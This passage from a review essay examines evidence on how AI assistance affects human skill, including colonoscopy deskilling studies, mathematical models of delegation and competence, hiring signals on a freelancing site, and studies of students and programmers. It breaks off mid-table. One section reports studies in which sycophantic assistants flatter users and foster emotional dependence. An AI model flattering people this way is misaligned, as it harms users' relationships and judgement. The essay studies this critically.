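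A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring, has a similar problem. As Pedersen and colleagues describe it, doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, but they could have improved for other reasons in that time.

The Polish and Norwegian studies together suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists. A smaller drop in performance remains plausible when those who regularly use AI work a day without it.

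### More adenomas, but not more of the dangerous ones

AI generally raises the detection rate while it is on. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI increased the rate by a relative 20 per cent. Whether patients benefit as much is less certain.

In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,604 colonoscopies performed at a Chinese hospital before and after it adopted AI. They also looked at *advanced adenomas*, which are at least 10 mm across or have other worrying features.

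| Patients with at least one | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma of any kind | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Adenoma of 5 mm or less | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Adenoma of 10 mm or more | 4.95% | 4.91% |
| Advanced adenoma | 5.71% | 5.58% |

For every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors with AI found adenomas in about 22 more patients but advanced adenomas in about one fewer, a drop that could easily be due to chance. This is another before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients could have affected either figure. However, a randomised trial that Sánchez describes had similar results. AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

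The detection rate can rise like this because a 2 mm adenoma counts as much as a 20 mm one. When doctors work alone, a high rate probably reflects careful searching, which also turns up dangerous growths. Software that is especially good at pointing out tiny adenomas raises the rate without necessarily improving the rest of the search. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

Finding more growths also has drawbacks. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that doctors using AI remove about 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that are not precancerous, which adds to the risk of the procedure and the work of the laboratory. It also reports that no randomised trial has yet found that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

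That is not evidence that AI has no benefit. Some small adenomas might have grown into dangerous ones, and any reduction in cancers from removing them would take years to appear. Zhang and colleagues' margin of error is also consistent with AI increasing the odds of finding an advanced adenoma by up to about 8 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large continuing studies such as ACCEPT, which supplied the Polish data, as the way to find out whether higher detection leads to fewer cancers.

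The same uncertainty affects the Polish result. The detection rate fell by six points after AI was introduced, but the number of advanced adenomas found per unaided colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. Patients may therefore have lost less protection than the fall in the detection rate suggests. Advanced adenomas are rare, though, so the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

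## How reliance and skill loss feed each other

The Polish and Norwegian centres decided when their doctors had access to AI. Most people who use an assistant decide for themselves, task by task, and the choice depends partly on how well they can do the task alone. If an assistant helps someone this week, she will probably use it more next week and practise less. Her unaided work then gets worse relative to the assistant's, so she has more reason to ask for help. This loop can produce *dependence*, meaning reliance on an AI system that persists because a person has become less able or less willing to act without it.

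Some evidence supports each link. Krakauer cites an experiment by Storm and colleagues (2017), in which people who had looked up some answers online became more likely to look up others. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites figures for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Programmers accepted 30 per cent of its suggestions at first and 34 per cent after six months, and less experienced programmers accepted more. The rise isn't proof of growing reliance, because programmers may have learned to get better suggestions.

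According to research on pilots, weaker skill can increase reliance on automation, because pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and choose the autopilot more often. Krakauer cites a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which people's spatial memory declined over three years in proportion to their use of satellite navigation. The heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which suggests that the use came before the decline.

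Few studies follow the same people to see whether reliance weakens their skills and weaker skills then increase their reliance. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session. The longer studies mainly track trust and reliance, not whether people can still reason independently. In one of them, by Kahr and colleagues, logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its faults. This result does not show what happened to their own judgement.

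### Four weeks of judging news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, because it tested people with and without AI over four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, 67 adults judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer. Finally, the participants judged new items alone.

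With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in identifying fake news, and people recognised real news about as well as before.

Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after using the AI caused at least part of the 15-point drop, and that people partly recovered between sessions. People who had forgotten how to spot fakes should also have done badly at the start of the last session, before they talked to the chatbot. But participants' accuracy then was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, with a margin of error from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

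The experiment had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom could also have contributed. Another 28 people dropped out before the end, and the researchers had only 49 news items to draw on.

Participants showed some signs of growing reliance on the chatbot. The share of their messages that agreed with it, estimated by counting key phrases, rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent. Agreeing was usually sensible, though, because the researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong. Eighteen participants began by doubting the chatbot and ended by crediting it with teaching them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole had not improved.

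The researchers also fixed how much AI everyone used, so the experiment tests only one part of the loop, how using AI affects people's later work without it. It can't show whether the people who got worse would have chosen more help from AI.

### Emotional dependence and skill dependence

A person can depend on an assistant without having lost any skill. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic assistants affect people's relationships, using five studies with 3,075 participants. One three-week study used a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people who talked to a sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

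Relying on an assistant for company could also reinforce itself by making other people's company seem worse in comparison. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattering replies also raised people's trust in an assistant and how likely they said they were to return. A developer that tunes its product on approval ratings or return visits could therefore strengthen this dependence without intending to.

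In a four-week experiment described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who spent more time each day with a chatbot ended up more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for initial dependence. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and there was no comparison group without one. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have both used it more and become more dependent on it.

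Researchers measure emotional dependence with questionnaires, such as the one scored from 1 to 5 in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers a trial by OpenAI and MIT. A high score indicates that someone feels she needs the chatbot, but the questionnaire doesn't test whether she can still write a difficult letter or settle an argument without it. A pupil who can no longer subtract fractions alone may feel no attachment to her assistant. Unwillingness to keep trying need not come from emotional attachment either, since the adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments gave up on problems more readily after only a few minutes of help.

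People can also keep using an AI system for reasons outside the loop. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and drifted into discussing personal matters, often without noticing. Many worried about becoming dependent but carried on because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. They had lacked good alternatives from the start, so their reliance doesn't show that the chatbot had made them less able to cope.

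### A model of skill and delegation

If reliance and skill affect each other, small initial differences between people could grow large. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work out when this would happen. They model a learner who faces a steady supply of similar tasks. Her unaided skill, $\theta$, and the share of tasks she delegates to an AI, $p$, both run from 0 to 1. The AI's skill is $\theta_a$. Work done with skill $\theta$ has an average error of $(1-\theta)^2$.

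Skill changes at this rate, where a dot means the rate of change over time:

$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

Here $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is learning from practice. It is larger when the learner does more tasks herself and when she still makes large errors to learn from. The term $\Delta p\,\theta$ is decay from disuse, and $\Delta$ sets its strength. Delegation depends on how the learner's average error, $E = (1-\theta)^2$, compares with the AI's, $E_a = (1-\theta_a)^2$:

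$$\dot{p} = \kappa\,p(1-p)(E - E_a)$$

She delegates more when her error is larger and less when it is smaller. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep $\theta$ and $p$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that delegation never changes, perhaps because a teacher sets it. Then only the first equation matters, and skill always settles where learning and decay balance:

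$$\theta^{*} = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and $p = 0.3$, this is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or about 0.54. Each level of $p$ leads to only one long-run level of skill, so a novice and an expert who both delegate 30 per cent of their tasks end up equally skilled. Long-run skill falls gradually as delegation increases.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the learner reaches full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, she delegates everything and has no skill left. A boundary curve divides the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. It passes through a balance point where the learner is exactly as good as the AI and her learning exactly offsets her decay:

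$$\theta = \theta_a, \qquad p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

The balance is unstable, so a small push in either direction grows.

Huang and Vishnoi's default case has an AI with a skill of 0.5, $\kappa = 3$ and $\Delta = 2$, which puts the balance point at a skill of 0.5 and one-third delegation. Their learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30 per cent of her tasks. Her initial rates of change are

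$$\dot{\theta} = 0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.42 - 0.24) \approx 0.043$$

$$\dot{p} = 3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times (0.36 - 0.25) \approx 0.069$$

Both are positive, so at first she gets better at the task and relies more on the AI. Solving the equations numerically gives the rest of her path. A unit of time here has no fixed length in days.

| Time | Share delegated | Unaided skill | Average error in finished work | Skill if she had never used AI |
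|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

Her skill peaks at about 0.43 and then falls, because she delegates so much that decay outweighs learning. If she had kept delegation at 30 per cent, her skill would have risen towards 0.54 and overtaken the AI's, and the AI would no longer have looked better. But her delegation rises faster than her skill, passing one-third when her skill is only about 0.42.

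A learner with the same skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20 per cent ends up at full skill, because that is below the boundary of about 24 per cent. For a skill of 0.2, the boundary is only about 6 per cent by Huang and Vishnoi's approximation. In this model, to reach full skill, beginners must delegate much less early on than people who already have some skill.

The average error in her finished work never rises above its starting value, even as her unaided skill falls by almost three-quarters. Without AI, her work would have been slightly worse at first, equally good after about a quarter of a time unit, and much better from then on.

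Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts below the AI's level always reaches a point after which she would have done better work without it. The proof depends on the assumption that practice eventually takes anyone to perfect skill, and therefore past any imperfect AI. This may be reasonable for fractions, but not for chess, where no amount of practice would let a person catch up with the best programs.

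### Why a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely

A learner stops increasing her delegation only once she is as good as the AI. If the AI improves, she has further to go, and her reliance keeps growing for longer on the way. Better AI also moves the balance point to a lower level of delegation. For an AI with a skill of 0.8, and $\Delta = 2$ as before, it is at

$$p = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 1.6} \approx 0.11$$

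A competent worker with a skill of 0.7 who delegates 20 per cent of her tasks can end with full skill or none, depending only on which AI she uses. She is better than the weaker AI, so if she uses that one she delegates less and less and reaches full skill. The stronger AI is better than she is. Its boundary curve never falls as skill rises, so at a skill of 0.7 the boundary is at most 11 per cent. She delegates more than that, so she ends up delegating everything and losing all her skill.

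Huang and Vishnoi prove that this holds generally. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the boundary falls towards zero, so almost anyone who delegates at all ends up with no skill. But the finished work also improves, with average error falling from 0.09 when the worker works alone to 0.04 when the stronger AI does everything. The stronger AI therefore makes losing the skill more likely but, as long as the AI remains available, less harmful to the quality of the work.

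People can respond only to the AI performance they perceive, so their beliefs about the AI also matter. In a variant of the model, learners who overestimate the AI delegate at a wider range of skill levels, and more of them reach the low-skill outcome.

### Availability and transparency

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the AI is always there. Krakauer's model, published in July 2026, asks what happens when a tool becomes easier or harder to get. It has four main quantities, each between 0 and 1:

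- *Competence*, $\iota$, is how well a person performs when the tool is gone.
- *Reliance*, $x$, is how likely she is to hand a step of a task to the tool.
- *Availability*, $a$, is how readily she can use it.
- *Transparency*, $\tau$, is the share of the tool's workings that she could reconstruct in her own mind.

By this measure a paper map is fairly transparent and satellite navigation is not. Competence and reliance change as follows:

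$$\dot{\iota} = r(1-x)(\tau - \iota) - \mu x\,\iota$$

$$\dot{x} = \beta a T(1-x) - [\alpha(1-a) + \epsilon]\,x$$

Competence grows towards $\tau$ as a person does steps herself and decays as she hands them over. Temptation, $T = 1/(1+e^{k(\iota-\iota_c)})$, is close to 0 while competence is well above a threshold $\iota_c$, which Krakauer sets at 0.5, and rises to nearly 1 as competence drops below it. The constant $k$ sets how steep the rise is. The last term of the second equation reduces reliance, and does so faster when the tool is hard to get. The other constants set the speed of each process.

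With Krakauer's baseline constants and a fully transparent tool, two people with the same availability of 0.6 can be in opposite stable states. One has a competence of 0.99 and hands about 1 per cent of steps to the tool, while the other has a competence of 0.19 and hands over about 78 per cent. The state a person ends up in depends on what she had learned before she got the tool and how much she already relied on it.

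The competent state exists only up to an availability of about 0.87. If an employer raises availability from 0.8 to 0.9, workers who had been managing well begin to rely on the tool, their competence falls below the threshold, and the temptation to use the tool then erodes it further. The employer could have prevented this by staying at 0.8, but returning to 0.8 afterwards doesn't undo it. Competence recovers only if availability drops below about 0.38. This dependence of a system's state on its history as well as on present conditions is called *hysteresis*.

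This is because how much a worker uses the tool depends on its availability multiplied by her temptation to use it. A competent worker feels almost no temptation, so she hardly uses the tool even when it is nearly always available. A dependent worker's temptation is hundreds of times stronger and close to its maximum. For her to recover, the tool has to become scarce enough that she does many steps herself despite wanting help, and she has to keep doing so until her competence is back above the threshold.

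People who have never learned the skill start below the threshold, so in this model their competence collapses at any availability above about 0.38. Krakauer concludes that children should learn arithmetic before they get calculators, and programming before they get coding agents.

Krakauer makes a stronger claim about transparency, that if $\tau$ is below the temptation threshold, no one keeps her competence, however skilled she was. But this result follows largely from the model's setup. The first equation lowers competence towards $\tau$ even in someone who does every step herself. In the simulations that vary transparency, he also caps everyone's starting competence at $\tau$, so an expert who picks up an opaque tool begins with less skill than she had before. He says that the model covers only people who always work with tools, which limits what it can show about an expert who sometimes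 works without the tool.

He places language models twice on his map of tools, once as a tool that builds skill when users reconstruct and check its answers, and once as a tool that erodes skill when they simply accept them. He estimated both positions because he had no data to calculate them from.

### How strong is the evidence for a tipping point?

Krakauer grades the published evidence for each part of his model. The main grades are these:

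| Part of the model | Grade |
|---|---|
| Practice builds competence, up to a ceiling | Strong |
| Unused competence decays | Strong |
| People hand over more when a tool is available and their competence is low | Strong |
| Reliance on one task leads to reliance on the next | Strong |
| Earlier learning sets how much availability a person can tolerate | Strong |
| Opaque tools leave nothing to rebuild | Strong |
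| Two stable states exist at the same availability | Moderate, indirect |
| Performance with the tool stays high while competence without it falls | Moderate, short-term |

Krakauer adds that the evidence for the last two is only correlational, and treats them as predictions. This fairly separates the model's ingredients from what they produce in combination. However, the "strong" grade for earlier learning seems too generous. The evidence is that pilots who lack recent practice fly worse, that heavy users of satellite navigation lose spatial memory, and that abacus experts can calculate without an abacus. This shows that practice and training matter, but not that competence suddenly collapses at some level of availability. If the two stable states are still a prediction, the threshold between them is too. The figures 0.87 and 0.38 come from the constants he chose.

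Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate model, in which human capability collapses when the AI's capability passes about 0.85. They state that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states. Even the decay rates are uncertain, because each comes from a single measured decline. One of these, the fall in adenoma detection in Poland, may have had other causes.

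Park and colleagues also fitted their capability equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it matched the scores closely. But they used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation instead of letting delegation respond to skill, so the match doesn't test the loop. They acknowledge that it can't establish that technology caused the decline.

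### Which assumptions matter

Huang and Vishnoi's model has two possible outcomes because it assumes that people delegate more as their own work gets worse relative to the AI's. When delegation is fixed, the model still includes learning, forgetting and a useful AI, but it has only one outcome. In the model, nothing else affects how much people delegate. But a student facing a closed-book exam has a reason to practise even if the AI does better work, and an employer can require staff to handle some cases alone. If such reasons keep delegation roughly constant, there is only one outcome, in which people have some skill.

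The models also oversimplify by counting each delegated task as lost practice, if people keep thinking while they get help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's skill gains depended more on how much they reasoned independently while the AI was available than on how often they asked it for help. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a similar result from Riedl and Bogert, who followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with AI feedback.

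Huang and Vishnoi tried a variant in which people learn from the AI's work. The outcome with full delegation remains, but skill there no longer falls to zero. If $b$ is the strength of this learning, skill settles at

$$\frac{b\,\theta_a}{b+\Delta}$$

If the AI's skill is 0.8 and learning is as strong as decay, that value is 0.4, which would be a gain for a complete beginner and a serious loss for an expert.

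In another variant, the quality of the AI's work depends partly on the user's skill, as it might when she has to guide and revise a long report. The more the quality depends on her skill, the less she gains by delegating when that skill is low. If it depended entirely on her skill, delegating would not change the quality and the loop would disappear. With any less dependence, there were still two outcomes in their analysis.

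A less obvious assumption is that the number of tasks stays the same. A programmer who takes on twice as many tasks and delegates half of them does as much herself as before, but in the equations, her practice halves. This matters for AI because one of its main attractions is that it lets people get more done.

The models disagree most about recovery. In Krakauer's model, the less competent people are, the faster they learn from each step they do themselves, so taking the tool away restores skill fairly quickly. In Huang and Vishnoi's, learning starts slowly when skill is near zero. Park and colleagues assume that learning depends so heavily on existing skill that, after a decade of delegation, a society might need centuries of practice to recover. These differences come from the learning curve each model assumes. None of the models' equations allows for Bjork and Bjork's point that people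 relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it.

### Predictions that researchers could test

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model from records of who delegated which tasks and how well the work turned out. Researchers would have to pick some tasks at random for people to do without AI, because people who choose for themselves will probably keep the tasks they find easy. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the method only with invented data.

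Three predictions follow from the model. People who start above the estimated boundary should delegate more over time and lose skill, while those who start below it should delegate less and gain skill. Near the boundary, a small early change, such as a few weeks of required practice, should change where some people end up. The boundary should fall when a better AI arrives. It would count against the model if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled, or if people's positions relative to the boundary did not help predict their later unaided work.

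The news experiment could not test these predictions, because the participants didn't choose how much to use the chatbot. They partly recovered within two weeks, which suggests a passing effect more than lasting dependence, though four weeks may be too short for such dependence to develop.

Krakauer proposes a more direct test of hysteresis. Researchers would make a tool steadily more available to the same people until their unaided skill fell, then make it less available in steps. If he is right, their skill should stay low even when availability returns to levels at which their skill had earlier been high. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also introduced a tool and then removed it, but all at once, and the experienced doctors had shown little loss of skill to recover from.

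## When good work no longer shows a person's ability

Krakauer's test would require researchers to measure people's unaided skill repeatedly. Teachers and employers seldom do this. They mostly judge ability from finished work, such as an essay, a program or a job application. This made sense as long as people without the ability found such work hard to produce.

### How much a good essay proves

A good essay is evidence of ability only if able writers produce good essays more often than weak writers do. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

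$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{good})}=\frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{weak})}$$

The left side is the odds that the writer of a good essay is able. It equals the odds before anyone read the essay, multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how often able writers produce good essays divided by how often weak writers do.

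Suppose half the pupils in a class are able writers, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The first two rows of this table are invented, and the others follow from them:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able writers who hand in a good essay | 80% | 90% |
| Weak writers who hand in a good essay | 20% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.29 |
| Chance that the writer of a good essay is able | 80% | 56% |
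| Chance that the writer of a poor essay is able | 20% | 25% |

Before AI, a good essay raised the teacher's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. With AI, it raises the estimate only to 56 per cent, although nobody in the class has become better or worse at writing. She still learns nearly as much from a poor essay, but only a fifth of the class now hands one in, down from half.

An able pupil who never uses AI loses out too, because the teacher can't tell her essay from the others. The teacher could distinguish strong writers from weak ones again by setting a harder task that weak writers fail even with AI. But success would then show that a pupil can write well with AI, not that she can write well alone.

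### Cover letters on a freelancing site

Economists call this kind of hard-to-produce evidence a *signal*, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. In Spence's account, anyone could improve her chances by putting in more effort, but only more able people find it worthwhile because the work is easier for them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether AI had stopped such a signal from indicating ability on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal.

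They studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to its job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering her bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it reflected the effort a worker had put into her application, and that effort predicted whether she would complete the job.

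After AI writing tools spread, employers gave much less weight to how well a proposal was tailored to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of that tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, as the essay example would suggest. Workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored gained the most from the tool, so letters also became more alike in quality. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the site's tool caused.

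Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises her past work on the site, rose by 22 per cent. Relying on reputation favours established workers over able newcomers. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in workers' ability, so reputation may be a poor guide to ability.

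It is unclear how much worse hiring has become. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and found that employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion in the five months after the tool's launch. Employers in the real market still had some information, and job completion is a crude measure of how well someone did the work.

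### Better essays without more knowledge

In education, researchers can compare a piece of work directly with what its author knows. Yizhou Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, the experiment with 117 university students mentioned earlier. The students spent two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay in English, their second language. They then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned them to revise alone, with ChatGPT, with a human writing expert, or with software that checked their writing.

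The ChatGPT group improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, including the one with the expert. But the groups did not differ detectably on a test of the material or on a second test of applying it to healthcare. A teacher ranking the students by how much their essays improved would have put the ChatGPT group first, though there was no sign that its students had learned more.

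The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to give advice but not to write the essay. Some students still copied its example sentences to meet the marking criteria.

The students may still have learned something from ChatGPT. They had it for only an hour, after they had done the reading, and each group had 35 people or fewer, so a modest difference in knowledge could have gone unnoticed. The tests also covered the essay's subject and not writing, so some students may have become better writers.

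The evidence that ChatGPT made students monitor themselves less is weaker than summaries of the experiment suggest. In the activity logs, students with ChatGPT monitored their work about as often as those who revised alone. The groups differed in the order of their actions, as students with ChatGPT kept going back to it between edits, while those working alone more often went back to the reading.

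### Supervised and unsupervised scores

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a similar split on ALEKS, the online mathematics platform and source of the 3.2 million interactions mentioned earlier. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. If students were using AI, their behaviour should have changed mainly on the word problems.

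The study-time data cover 2015 to 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 per cent in college, 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school. It did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use AI.

The scores come from a much smaller set of answers to a placement test, which colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student can take. The platform's adaptive software chose most of the questions, but about one in 30 was chosen at random, and the researchers used only the answers to those.

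| | Answers | Change in the odds of a correct answer, word problems relative to graph problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6,698 | down 25% |
| Unsupervised | 3,223 | up 85% |

If students would otherwise have got 60 per cent of the word problems right, a 25 per cent fall in the odds of a correct answer would lower their score to about 53 per cent, and an 85 per cent rise would lift it to about 74 per cent. Someone who saw only the unsupervised scores would think students were getting better at word problems.

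The rise in unsupervised performance is hard to explain without AI use during the test. The fall in supervised performance is less certain, because its margin of error runs from 2 to 44 per cent and the researchers measured study time in a different group of students from those who took the placement test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation fits both results, but the two could have different causes. If students' reading had declined over the same years, they would have done worse on supervised word problems, while AI use hid the decline in unsupervised work. Reduced practice still seems more likely, because students also spent less time studying the same kind of problem.

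Misleading answers also affect what the software teaches. ALEKS uses a student's answers to estimate what she has mastered and choose what to teach next. If a chatbot supplied the answers, ALEKS may count topics she doesn't know as mastered and move her on to harder ones.

### Estimating ability from assisted work

If help makes scores too high, a teacher might hope to correct for it. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, by Wu, Belem and colleagues, shows how far off a prediction can be without that correction. The experiment gave 124 adults puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the score by a fraction of a point.

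The researchers measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute, and used each person's rate in the middle phase to predict their rate in the last. A single formula for everyone underestimated the 75 people who had not used AI by 0.15 objects per minute on average, and overestimated the 49 who had by 0.22. If assisted and unaided work were equally good evidence of ability, the formula should have fitted both groups. The gap between them, 0.37, is about a tenth of the average rate in the last phase. It may exist partly because help inflated the middle scores and partly because people who got help learned less.

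To separate ability from performance, Wu and colleagues used a *latent-ability model*, which treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from things that researchers can observe. Each person has an ability $\theta_1$ in the first phase and $\theta_3$ in the last. Higher ability makes her more accurate ($A$) and reduces the logarithm of her response time ($R$):

$$A_t = \mu_A + \theta_t + \text{noise}, \qquad R_t = \mu_R - \theta_t + \text{noise}$$

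The constants $\mu_A$ and $\mu_R$ are averages. Using both measures helps because someone can be accurate but slow. The change in ability is

$$\theta_3 - \theta_1 = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta_1 + \alpha_s\,\text{Solo} + \text{noise}$$

*Solo* is the share of her middle-phase time that she spent working on each puzzle before asking for help. The model leaves out her middle-phase scores and estimates her ability only from the unaided phases, so $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ correspond roughly to $K_0$ and $K_1$, though without a delay or a new kind of problem.

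The estimates were $\alpha_0 = 0.67$ and $\alpha_\theta = -0.53$, on a scale where one unit is about a standard deviation of initial ability. An average person therefore gained 0.67, while someone who started one unit above average gained about 0.14, probably because she had less left to learn. People who spent more time working alone also tended to gain more. Each additional minute alone, out of 20, predicted 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests for help predicted nothing once the model accounted for initial ability.

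The link with solo time is only just distinguishable from zero, and people chose when to ask for help. The random assignment is better evidence of causation, but its result is less precise. People's rates rose by 1.95 objects per minute without access to AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. One would expect this order if help displaced learning, but chance could explain the differences.

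### Can people judge their own assisted work?

A person may not know what she can do on her own, even though she knows how much help she had. People often misjudge even how well they are doing with AI.

The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

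The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with newer tools, in which ten of the original programmers were an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI and 47 new recruits 4 per cent faster. Neither result was clearly different from zero, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

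The misjudgement may have outlasted the slowdown, but this is hard to check. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR knows of only one study that measured perceived and actual gains in the same people, its own trial of 16 programmers.

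*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks, and that using AI made the error worse. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) proposes that people can roughly sense how their own thinking is going but not how an AI's work is going, which may explain the error. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), AI raised people's test scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four.

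People also lose track of which parts of their work were their own. In the experiment in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants tried to recall whether they or an AI had come up with particular ideas, and which of them had written the ideas up. When they had worked without AI, they were clearly more confident in their correct answers about an idea's origin than in their wrong ones. When an idea had come from one source and the writing from the other, their confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. Asking people how much of an essay they wrote is therefore a poor way to learn what they can do when the essay itself no longer shows it.

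But AI users don't always overrate what they have gained. In their experiment at Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much access to AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores on the later unaided test. Those without access guessed that it would have added 25.5 percentage points, while those with access guessed 3.0, close to the actual 3.9. The students with access had already taken one test alone after using AI, so they may have seen how little of the benefit lasted. The METR programmers had no comparable feedback, since nobody can do the same task both with and without AI and compare the times.

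### The stock–formation gap

Finished work and people's own reports are not reliable guides to unaided skill, and the records that AI companies keep don't provide the missing information. Aysa Fan calls this the *stock–formation gap*. "Stock" refers to people using a skill they have largely formed already, and "formation" to people still acquiring one. The same person can be in both groups, as when an experienced programmer learns a new library.

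| | Usage records | Learning experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Millions of conversations | Tens of people to about 1,000 |
| Who is in them | Mostly skilled workers | Mostly students and beginners |
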